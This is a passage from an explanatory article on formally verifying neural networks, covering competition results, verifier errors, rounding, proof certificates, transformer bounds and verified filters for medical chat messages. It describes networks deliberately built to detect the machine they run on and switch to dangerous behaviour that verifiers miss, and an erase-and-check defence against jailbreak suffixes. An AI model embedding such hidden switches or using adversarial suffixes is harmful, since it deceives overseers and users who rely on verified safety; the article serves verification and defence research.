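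A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. A tool therefore gains on average from guessing if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. A hospital that relies on a proof of a dose limit would need an error rate much lower than 6.25%. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

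Developers choose the settings for their own tools, so a hospital's engineers may get worse results with the same software. Several organisers also develop competing tools, and participants propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the 16 benchmarks in the 2025 regular track, which consists of benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for. The tool's lead didn't depend on those four, since it scored at least 99 on each of the other 12.

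The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues gives these counts for the regular track:

| Tool | Main method | Outside licence | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | Proved 2025 | Refuted 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | Gurobi, for some benchmarks | 1 | 1 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | conflict-driven clause learning with bounds | Gurobi | 2 | 4 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
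| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | closed source, free for academic research | 3 | 3 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | zonotopes, input and ReLU splits | MATLAB | 4 | 6 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | star sets, plus a statistical method | MATLAB | 5 | 5 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | star sets | none required | 6 | 11 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | none | 7 | 12 | 1,122 | 317 |

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances, or 95%. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left open concerned image classifiers. A settled instance isn't necessarily good news about the network, because 42% of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers in the extended track, it refuted 43 of 45 robustness properties and proved none.

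A large share of the totals also comes from one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 of the instances. Its two small networks classify sentences, and one was trained on medical questions, so safeNLP is the competition's closest benchmark to medicine or law. Neither edition included a dosing network or a network that scores people.

### Why the size of a network says little

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). One of the smallest, which comes from a benchmark on controlling a small drone, has 275. α,β-CROWN settled every instance on both in 2025, yet it failed on many networks of intermediate size:

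| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

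The properties for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. If only one pixel can vary, most ReLUs may stay active or stay inactive whatever its value, so the verifier has few cases to split. Verifiers also had about 20 minutes per instance for VGG-16, against 100 seconds for the vision transformers. The transformer benchmark excludes instances that a basic form of CROWN could prove easily and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Its success rates are therefore for hard problems, and the rate on ordinary images would be higher.

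The relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided ReLUs. Its authors rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more of them. For example, suppose a value z inside a network always lies between 1 and 3. A ReLU applied to z is always active, so the verifier never needs to split it. But z also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

and both of these ReLUs are undecided. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the relusplitter instances in 2025, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. The networks come from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, on which nnenum settled every original instance. Some of the others are image classifiers, so the rewriting doesn't account for the whole drop.

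Larger input changes do not always make a proof harder either. For the 2026 edition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness:

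| Images and largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

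On CIFAR-10, the verifier timed out less often for the larger changes, probably because training against larger changes leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. Such training also lowers accuracy considerably. The first two rows show that the available computing time can change which network appears safer. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66%, against 60% for the wide one, but if the networks were in fact robust on every image that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The 2,994 timeouts took more than 800 hours in total.

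Most of these properties concern very small changes to one input. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The ACAS Xu properties instead cover wide ranges of five inputs. This makes them a better guide to the vancomycin network, which also has five inputs and a property over wide ranges. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

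Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses the construction from the hardness proofs to encode 100 random 3SAT puzzles with known answers as networks. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all of them right. PyRAT found a counterexample for each of the 50 puzzles that have a solution but proved only nine of the other 50 unsolvable. The puzzles have at most 100 variables, so these results don't conflict with the hardness theorems.

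### How many answers were wrong

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice because they had found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. In the strict count, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property when the organisers rerun it. The tolerant count also includes counterexamples that fall short of a violation by no more than 0.000001. An error can be a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample.

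| Tool | Errors, strict count | Errors, tolerant count | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |

The strict count missed many contradictions. On CIFAR-100's 200 instances, it credits NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. NNV won the benchmark under the strict count, but under the tolerant count it received 19 penalties and a score of zero. Its developers say that for larger networks they also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may have caused the errors.

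SoundnessBench shows more directly which count to trust, because the right answers are known. Its networks have deliberately built-in counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and in 2025 all 50 properties were false. NeuralSAT found 30 of the counterexamples but reported 12 properties as proved. CORA found none and reported 18 as proved. The strict count gave full points for all 30 of these false proofs, while the tolerant count penalised them all.

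The tolerant count can err in the other direction. If a property holds by a margin of less than 0.000001, a tool may prove it correctly and still receive a penalty when another tool submits a near miss. PyRAT's two errors might be of this kind, since its developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

SobolBox's developer describes its proofs as unsound. The tool samples inputs, moves the most extreme ones further with an optimiser, and reports a property as proved if none of the resulting outputs violates it. This is testing, so it can miss violations, just as the ten test inputs missed the fault in the one-unit network. On safeNLP's 1,080 properties, SobolBox reported 795 proofs, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 647 of the properties, so at least 362 of the reported proofs contradict a counterexample. In the 2026 version, a separate mode for networks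 with binary inputs no longer reports proofs.

The sound-by-design tools have low overall error rates. NeuralSAT's 17 errors are about 0.7% of its answers, and CORA's 20 are about 1.1%. But on SoundnessBench, 12 of NeuralSAT's 42 answers were false proofs. On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the true overall rates may be higher.

This also applies to α,β-CROWN, which had no errors in either count. It was the only tool with a score on the drone benchmark, so there were no results from other tools that could contradict its 68 proofs. It found all 50 counterexamples in SoundnessBench, but its own team had proposed the benchmark, and every participant could read in the description that all the properties were false. The 2026 version has 60 instances and two networks, and its description no longer reveals the answer.

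The 2026 rules no longer accept counterexamples whose inputs lie slightly outside X, but they allow near misses in the output. If a counterexample's output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported it still earns full points, and the organisers do not count it against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore still both score when they give opposite answers to a borderline question.

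Errors in counterexamples are easier to find than errors in proofs. Agate, which came last in 2026, had a late bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples for submission. The organisers' reruns exposed the invalid counterexamples, and the developer has since fixed the bug. A comparable bug in the code that produces proofs could go unnoticed for years. This risk matters more for Vibecheck because a language model wrote much of the program. Its second place suggests that other tools contradicted few of its answers, which is some evidence of soundness but doesn't replace checking the proofs.

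### Rounding on real machines

Computers usually store a network's numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits. The order of additions then affects the result. In exact arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 1

but in single precision 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, and the result is 0. If the machine subtracts the large numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units and may add the parts in a different order from an ordinary processor. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input, and a counterexample close to the limit may hold on one machine and fail on another.

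In ordinary trained networks these differences are usually tiny, but a malicious developer can enlarge them. The small sum above could act as a switch that is always 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on a particular machine, and the network could behave dangerously whenever the switch is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss this behaviour. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses this idea to build networks that detect the precision or the order of operations of the machine they run on. All the verifiers tested in the paper proved properties that the deployed networks violated.

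A verifier can be sound in two senses. It is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Practical soundness is harder to achieve because the verifier has to account for every order in which the machine might carry out its additions.

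For a network from a trusted developer, a safety margin can solve most of the rounding problem. Suppose engineers show that rounding errors in the proposed dose change the predicted concentration by at most 0.01 units. If they then use the verifier to prove a limit of 19.99 instead of 20, rounding can't push the concentration above 20. The margin doesn't help against a network with a hidden switch, where rounding can change the output by any amount.

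Quantization changes a network much more than ordinary rounding does. To save memory and energy, developers replace the weights with coarser numbers, sometimes only −1 and 1. This produces a different function, so a proof about the original network no longer applies. Developers can verify the quantized network directly, as in the traffic-sign benchmark, which uses binarised networks. They can also use a verifier that lets each weight vary within a small range. A proof that covers every combination of weights in these ranges also covers a quantized network whose weights all lie inside them, provided that the machine doesn't also round the values between layers. The latest version of NNV supports such weight changes, according to Ladner and colleagues.

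### Proofs that another program can check

A hospital could require a verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check, so the hospital would not have to trust the verifier itself. Kaulen and colleagues describe such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which currently requires evidence only for counterexamples.

The network with two ReLUs shows what such a certificate contains. There a and b lie between −1 and 1, u = a + b, v = a − b, and the property is that y = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) never exceeds 2.5. Branch and bound proved this with three final cases. For each one, the certificate lists which inequalities to add up and what to multiply them by:

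| Case | Bound on y | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| u < 0 | (a − b + 2)/2 | ½ for a ≤ 1, ½ for −b ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| u ≥ 0, v < 0 | a + b | 1 for a ≤ 1, 1 for b ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 | 2a | 2 for a ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input, that each bound on y is correct, and that the sums give the stated results. It doesn't have to search for the cases or the multipliers, which takes most of a verifier's time. The checker can therefore be short enough for people to prove it correct, and it can compute with exact fractions. The verifier can then find its multipliers with fast, rounded arithmetic, because slightly wrong multipliers only make a bound looser, and the checker recomputes the bound.

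The size of a certificate depends mainly on the number of cases. A proof with 1,000 final cases for a network with 300 ReLUs may need several hundred multipliers per case, so the certificate would contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. It must also justify the bounds on the inputs of undecided ReLUs, because the straight lines above them depend on those bounds. This is manageable for a small dosing network, but in the worst case the certificate grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. Writing it also takes time that the verifier could spend on further cases, which is a disadvantage in a timed competition.

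Some developers use a less demanding safeguard. ACT, which came tenth in 2026, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that each value inside the network lies within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug. The check can miss bugs, but it takes little work, and engineers could apply it to any tool that exposes its bounds.

A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but usually not against rounding on the hospital's computer, and never against an incorrectly written property.

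### Using the tools outside the competition

Verifiers have become easier to obtain. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, part of a series on verifying these aircraft networks, shows how to call the competition's winner from MATLAB, which many engineers already use. The interface has been available since the first MATLAB release of 2026. NNV's successor, n2v, is fully open source and runs in Python without a MATLAB licence. The organisers of VNN-COMP have also published their evaluation platform, so a laboratory can run the same tests on its own server.

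The format for writing properties has also improved. In December 2025, Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. Version 1.0 couldn't directly express the hospital's dose limit or the benefits office's nationality rule. The dose limit adds an input (the current concentration c) to a multiple of an output (the dose), and version 1.0 couldn't combine inputs and outputs in this way. The developers of one aircraft benchmark worked around this by adding connections to the network that copied its inputs to the output. The nationality rule requires that two claimants who differ only in nationality receive the same risk score. Checking it means comparing two runs of one network, and version 1.0 allowed only one run.

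Version 2.0 can express both, as well as properties that involve several different networks. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track was available in the new format, though some tools used the old one when the new one contained something they could not handle. Ladner and colleagues plan to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

VNN-COMP examines a network's output for one input at a time. When a network controls something repeatedly, each output affects the next input. For example, a patient's dose today changes the concentration that the dosing network reads tomorrow. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presents the latest results of a separate competition for such closed loops, in which neural networks control physical systems. A verifier has to follow the set of possible states through the network, then through a model of the physical system, then through the network again. Any looseness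 in the bounds carries over to the next round, so bounds good enough for one step may be useless after fifty. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), participants submit each tool in a container that includes all the software it needs, and the organisers run all the tools on the same hardware.

Sometimes a proof about a single step is enough for the whole loop. If a verifier proves that the next dose keeps the concentration at or below the safe limit whenever it is already there, then by induction the concentration stays at or below the limit after any number of doses. The vancomycin property has this form. The conclusion holds only if each dose has taken full effect before the next measurement, the patient's other values stay within the verified ranges, and the model of the body is accurate about how much one unit of drug can raise the concentration.

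## Proofs about language models

The hospital's summariser and the benefits office's fact extractor take thousands of tokens and return text, whereas the vancomycin network takes five numbers and returns one. Verifiers can bound every operation in such transformers, but the bounds loosen much faster than in a ReLU network, and generating a summary takes hundreds of runs of the network instead of one. Researchers have therefore proved properties of small transformers that classify texts or images. For text, they have also tried verifying only a small network on top of a language model.

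### Why transformers are harder to bound

In a ReLU network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight, but attention also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the score between two tokens is the sum of the products of matching coordinates in one token's query and the other's key. Suppose one coordinate of the query is q = 1 + t and the matching coordinate of the key is k = 1 − t, where t lies between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − t², which never exceeds 1. Interval bounds use only the fact that q and k each lie in [0, 2], so they give an upper bound of 4. The McCormick relaxation, the usual linear relaxation for products, gives qk ≤ 2q and qk ≤ 2k. Averaging these two bounds gives qk ≤ q + k = 2, which is tighter but still twice the true maximum.

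The verifier can tighten its approximation by splitting the range of t. Splitting a ReLU into its two linear cases removes the approximation, but 1 − t² remains curved however finely the range is split. Branch and bound on a transformer therefore can't count on reaching cases that need no approximation.

Softmax, which turns the scores into weights, poses a different problem. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight depends on every score. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 3 and 6, and each exponential can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. Each weight is then at least 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2 and at most 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. A verifier that bounds the weights separately computes a lower bound of 0.2 · 3 + 0.2 · 6 = 1.8 for the weighted average. But the weights must sum to 1, so the token with value 0 would need a weight of 0.6, which is above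 the maximum of 0.5. The true minimum of the weighted average is 2.25.

Most language models also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. For a vector of two numbers (z, −z), the result is (1, −1) if z is positive and (−1, 1) if z is negative, however small z is. If the bounds on z include zero, the verifier's bounds on the result have to include both vectors. Real networks add a small constant before dividing and use vectors with hundreds of coordinates, which makes the jump less abrupt, but dividing by an uncertain number still loosens the bounds.

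These errors grow with depth, because the bounds for one block of layers become the input ranges for the next. If each block only doubled the width of the bounds, twelve blocks would multiply it by 4,096.

Text poses difficulties that images don't, because a patient who rephrases a message replaces whole words rather than shifting a vector by 0.01. If each of ten words has five synonyms, the message has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. A verifier can put a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms, then compute bounds over all the boxes at once. This covers every combination of the listed words, and Kekatos and colleagues describe it as an established technique. But the list of synonyms may be wrong. Casadio and colleagues mention an earlier study in which replacing "good" with "best" could change whether one sentence follows from another.

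A language model also generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible summaries of 200 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. A verifier can discard most of them if its bounds show which tokens can't come next. But even if only two tokens remained possible at every step, there would still be 2²⁰⁰ summaries, or about 10⁶⁰.

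Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all tokens can in principle produce any text. The property "the summary never mentions an allergy that the record doesn't contain" is therefore false for every such model, although the probability of a violation may be tiny. A worst-case proof requires a model that always picks the most likely token, a sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens, or a property that limits the probability of a violation.

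### Experiments on small transformers

The experiments concern transformers that read an input once and assign it to a class, not models that generate text. The usual property to prove is that a small change to the input doesn't change the class.

Casadio and colleagues trace this work to Shi and colleagues, who in 2020 computed a lower bound on the margin between the correct class's score and the others' under small shifts of the word vectors. Their networks classified restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative. In 2021 Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, which propagates zonotopes through the transformer. DeepT proved robustness to larger shifts and handled much larger networks, though Casadio and colleagues put the networks in both studies at roughly a million parameters.

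Vertex-Softmax, the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, improves the softmax step. The verifier starts with an interval for each token's attention score and a number c that measures how much the correct class benefits from attention to that token. It must find the lowest possible average of the c values, weighted by attention. When one score grows and the others stay fixed, the average only rises or only falls. The minimum therefore occurs when every score is at one end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens.

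Most of these combinations are unnecessary. A higher score pulls the average towards that token's c. At the minimum, then, tokens with a c below the average have their highest scores, and tokens with a c above it have their lowest. Once the tokens are in order of c, the only open question is where to put the cut, and there are K + 1 places for it. For the three tokens with values 0, 3 and 6, the candidates are:

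| Tokens at their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3 |
| 0 | (0 + 3 + 6)/4 = 2.25 |
| 0 and 3 | (0 + 6 + 6)/5 = 2.4 |
| all | (0 + 6 + 12)/6 = 3 |

With 128 tokens the method checks 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10³⁸.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested it on images, which they cut into patches and treated as tokens. Every pixel could change by a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of images for which each verifier proved that the class stays the same:

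| Task | Largest pixel change | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digit 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digit 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Clothing, full block | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |

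The digit networks consist of an attention layer and a simple classifier, and their percentages refer only to images that the network classified correctly. The clothing network has a complete transformer block, which adds further layers after the attention, and its percentages refer to all images. It classifies 70.8% of them correctly, so its percentages could not exceed 70.8% even with a perfect verifier.

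The gains are large, but at a pixel change of 0.03, the success rate with 16 tokens falls from 77.8% for two classes to 1.2% for ten. Part of the reason may be that the ten-class network is less accurate than the two-class one (87.5% against 99.2%). But the verifier also has to prove that the correct class beats nine others instead of one. To prove that a language model's most likely next token stays the same, the verifier would have to show that this token beats tens of thousands of others.

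Vertex-Softmax is also fast. In one comparison on 24 small four-token problems, it proved 12, taking about 0.04 seconds each, while the branch-and-bound method of α,β-CROWN proved 7 and took 395 seconds on average. The sample is small, however, and older methods sometimes prove more. On a block with several attention heads, CROWN with tuned slopes proved 41.0% at a pixel change of 0.03, against 33.7% for Vertex-Softmax, but Vertex-Softmax proved more at 0.05.

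Proofs remain difficult for longer inputs. On artificial attention layers, Vertex-Softmax proved 18% of the properties with 4 tokens and 0.7% with 16. It proved none with 32 or more, a length that a single sentence of a patient's record can easily reach. Looser bounds explain only part of this decline. Between 4 and 128 tokens, the gap between the proved bound and the worst case that an attack could find grew from 0.46 to 0.54, while the average margin in those worst cases shrank from 0.25 to 0.01, leaving much less room for error.

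The softmax bounds are already the tightest that intervals on the scores allow. The remaining looseness arises because the verifier discards the dependencies between scores, bounds the values separately, and approximates the layers that follow. On the full block, computing the extra bounds that the method needs raised the time per image from 0.11 to 1.13 seconds, while the softmax calculation itself took 0.0002 seconds. All the tested networks had a single block and no layer normalisation, so the results are little guide to how quickly the bounds would loosen over dozens of blocks.

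### From small transformers to full-size models

In the survey by Casadio and colleagues, worst-case proofs for text cover networks of up to about a million parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million. The survey also lists guarantees for models with up to about a billion parameters, but they all come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the model, and holds only with a stated confidence.

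For large language models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a shift to other kinds of guarantee, some about distributions of prompts and others about rules that a monitor enforces while the system runs. There are also proofs about wrappers, which are ordinary software around the model. One wrapper, erase-and-check, deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If an attacker has added a string of up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the wrapper blocks the attack whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful. This worst-case guarantee covers every possible string of that length, but it doesn't limit what the language model would answer. Kekatos and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, say that statically verifying a whole system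 is currently impractical if it contains a large language model.

Language models are much larger than the vision transformers in the annual competition, which have at most 76,000 parameters. Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot from 2023, has 13 billion, about 170,000 times as many. A model with a trillion parameters has about 13 million times as many.

These ratios show that success rates on the competition's transformers can't be extrapolated to chatbots, because a verifier must do at least as much arithmetic as one run of the network, and usually far more. The competition's properties also concern a fixed list of classes, whereas a hospital cares about what a page of text leaves out. However, the ratios don't measure how much harder a proof would be, as the competition's results for VGG-16 showed. A proof about a large language model might be possible for a very narrow property, such as one that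 lets a single number in the prompt vary and concerns only the next token.

### Short proofs from an understanding of the model

Another approach starts from an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to name the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on every list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, this takes about 16.8 million runs.

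An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. There are only 2,016 pairs of different numbers from 1 to 64. For each pair, the prover can compute how much more attention the network pays to the larger number, then combine the results into a bound that covers all lists. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that explanations closer to its real workings gave tighter bounds.

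The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the network. Some of the weights look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they always cause the largest possible error. These errors compound when several occur in sequence, much as loose bounds do in a deep network. For the summariser, researchers would need to explain how a model with billions of parameters selects what to mention. Even then, they would have to define a correct summary before they could prove a bound on the model's accuracy.

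### Verifying a small filter on top of a language model

The workaround is to verify only what comes after the language model. In the ward's message filter, a language model with fixed weights, called the encoder, can turn each message into a vector, and a small ReLU network can use the vector to decide whether the message is medical. The verifier then examines only the small network.

Casadio and colleagues built such filters for two tasks. The first is to recognise medical questions, using 2,917 questions from online forums such as Reddit's r/AskDocs, 1,417 of them medical. Experts had graded the medical questions by risk, but few were serious, so Casadio and colleagues merged the grades into one class. A filter trained on these data can therefore recognise a medical question but not an emergency. The second task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because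 some laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. The data for this task contain 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar-looking sentences that ask something else.

The main experiments used an encoder with 22 million parameters. The verified part is a classifier with about 4,200 parameters, or about 0.02% of the whole. It takes 30 numbers, has 128 hidden units and returns two scores. Before any special training, it classified 94.5% of the medical test questions correctly.

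Current verifiers can handle this task easily. The competition's safeNLP benchmark covers both tasks and allows at most 20 seconds per property on average. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties within that limit, proving 433 and finding counterexamples to the other 647.

The difficulty is choosing the sets of vectors over which the property should hold. The simplest choice is a small cube around the vector of each known question. Casadio and colleagues compared these cubes with other shapes on the medical data. They also generated 11,209 variants of the questions by introducing typing errors, dropping or repeating words, and rephrasing the questions automatically, and counted how many variants had vectors inside the sets. ERAN, the verifier in this comparison, uses bounds without case splits.

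| Sets of vectors | Proved by ERAN | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| 989 cubes with sides of 0.01 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| 989 cubes with sides of 0.1 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| 989 boxes around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| one box around almost all medical questions | 0% | 37.13% |

Proofs for the small cubes have a high success rate, but they offer almost no protection because the cubes contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. If a patient makes one typing error, the input will almost certainly fall outside them. In 30 dimensions, making the sides ten times longer multiplies the volume of each cube by 10³⁰, and most proofs then fail.

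The boxes in the third row follow the language more closely. The program Polyjuice writes several rephrasings of each question, and the encoder turns them into vectors. The axes are then rotated to line up with the directions in which the data vary most, and the smallest box containing the vectors is used. These boxes contain about as many variants as the larger cubes, but ERAN could verify ten times as many of the boxes.

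Casadio and colleagues improved the results further by searching each box for the vector that the network handled worst and training the network on it. Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex, then verified 82.24% of the boxes, up from 61.57%, and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41%. Accuracy on ordinary test questions fell by one percentage point. On the harder chatbot task, Marabou never verified more than 46% of any set of boxes built from sentence variants.

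Even in the best result, at most 28.74% of the variants have a guarantee, because that figure includes variants in boxes that no verifier could prove. The variants also came from the same kinds of program that supplied the rephrasings, and real patients may word their messages in ways that these programs don't imitate.

Ordinary tests are therefore still necessary for messages outside the boxes. In a later experiment with more varied rephrasings, the specially trained medical filter recognised 97.4% of the medical test questions and 95.2% of their variants, compared with 93.3% and 89.6% without the special training. Casadio and colleagues also asked Vicuna-13b to do the filtering itself by refusing medical questions. It recognised about 70% of them, but some of its refusals still included medical advice. This is weak evidence about what current chatbots could do, because Vicuna dates from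 2023 and about 40% of its answers were lost to technical errors.

Casadio and colleagues tried two larger encoders, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and the medical filters built on them were less accurate. The boxes were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume, and a smaller share of them could be verified.

### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between verified vectors and the sentences they should represent. It is hard to inspect because nobody can run an encoder backwards to list the sentences whose embeddings fall in a given box of vectors.

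The gap can lead to proofs that cover hardly any text, as with the small cubes, and also to harmless counterexamples. A verifier may find a vector in a box that the filter would send to the front desk, even though no message has that vector. The 647 counterexamples in safeNLP are lists of 30 numbers, so they don't show that 647 possible messages would be misrouted. People therefore lose one of the main advantages of counterexamples, which is being able to look at one and judge whether it matters.

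The gap also causes a more troublesome problem: a box can contain sentences that don't belong there. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one answer was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If this sentence's vector lies in a verified box, the proof is valid but guarantees the wrong property, that the filter will treat the sentence as a question about identity. Vicuna also turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which is still a medical question but presumes a much longer illness.

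According to Casadio and colleagues, the program that writes the variants may change a sentence's meaning, or the encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together. To limit changes in meaning, they had people judge the variants and used automatic measures of similarity to filter them. They also excluded some alterations from the start, such as inserting negations into medical questions, since "no pain when straightening knee" doesn't mean the same as "pain when straightening knee".

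One proposal is for researchers to report three measurements together. Verifiability is the share of boxes that a verifier can prove. Generalisability is the share of new variants whose vectors lie in the boxes. Embedding error is the extent to which verified boxes also contain sentences of the wrong class. High verifiability is of little use if the other two are poor.

The harm from an embedding error depends on which class the developer verifies. Casadio and colleagues verify only boxes around the critical class, here the medical questions. Every message inside a proved box goes to the clinical team, so a non-medical message that lands there wastes only a little time. If a developer instead verified boxes around non-medical messages, the proof would guarantee that a report of chest pain that landed in one went to the front desk.

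The guarantee also depends on the encoder staying the same. If the hospital installs a newer version, the same messages will have different vectors. The proof about the classifier will still be correct, but patients' messages may no longer fall in the boxes it covers.

Better encoders could narrow the gap for single sentences, but some errors don't alter any sentence. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a genuine quotation can mislead when its qualifying sentence is missing, and that a correct statistic can be attached to the wrong population. The summariser can fail in the same way by copying "tolerates penicillin" from an old note and leaving out the reaction the patient had a year later. No box around the copied sentence can express this error, because the error lies in how the sentence relates to the rest of the record. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a specification would have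 to cover the claim, the evidence and the context together, and current certification tools don't accept such specifications as input.

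## Statistical guarantees for full-size language models

A hospital can run a full-size summariser many times and count the failures, although nobody can yet prove that the summariser behaves correctly on every record. Counting failures works for a model of any size, even one on another company's servers, because it requires only the model's answers. The conclusions the hospital can draw depend on how it chose the inputs, how many answers it collected, and who decided which answers were failures.

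### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have a probability of only α/2:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α/2, so p = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

Here α is the maximum allowed probability that the true rate falls outside the limits, and the method assigns half of it to the lower limit. At 99% confidence, α/2 is 0.005 and the upper limit is roughly 5.3/n, which gives the 0.53% stated earlier for 1,000 clean answers. An upper limit of one in a million requires about 5.3 million clean answers. If a clinician spent five minutes judging each answer, this would take about 250 years of full-time work.

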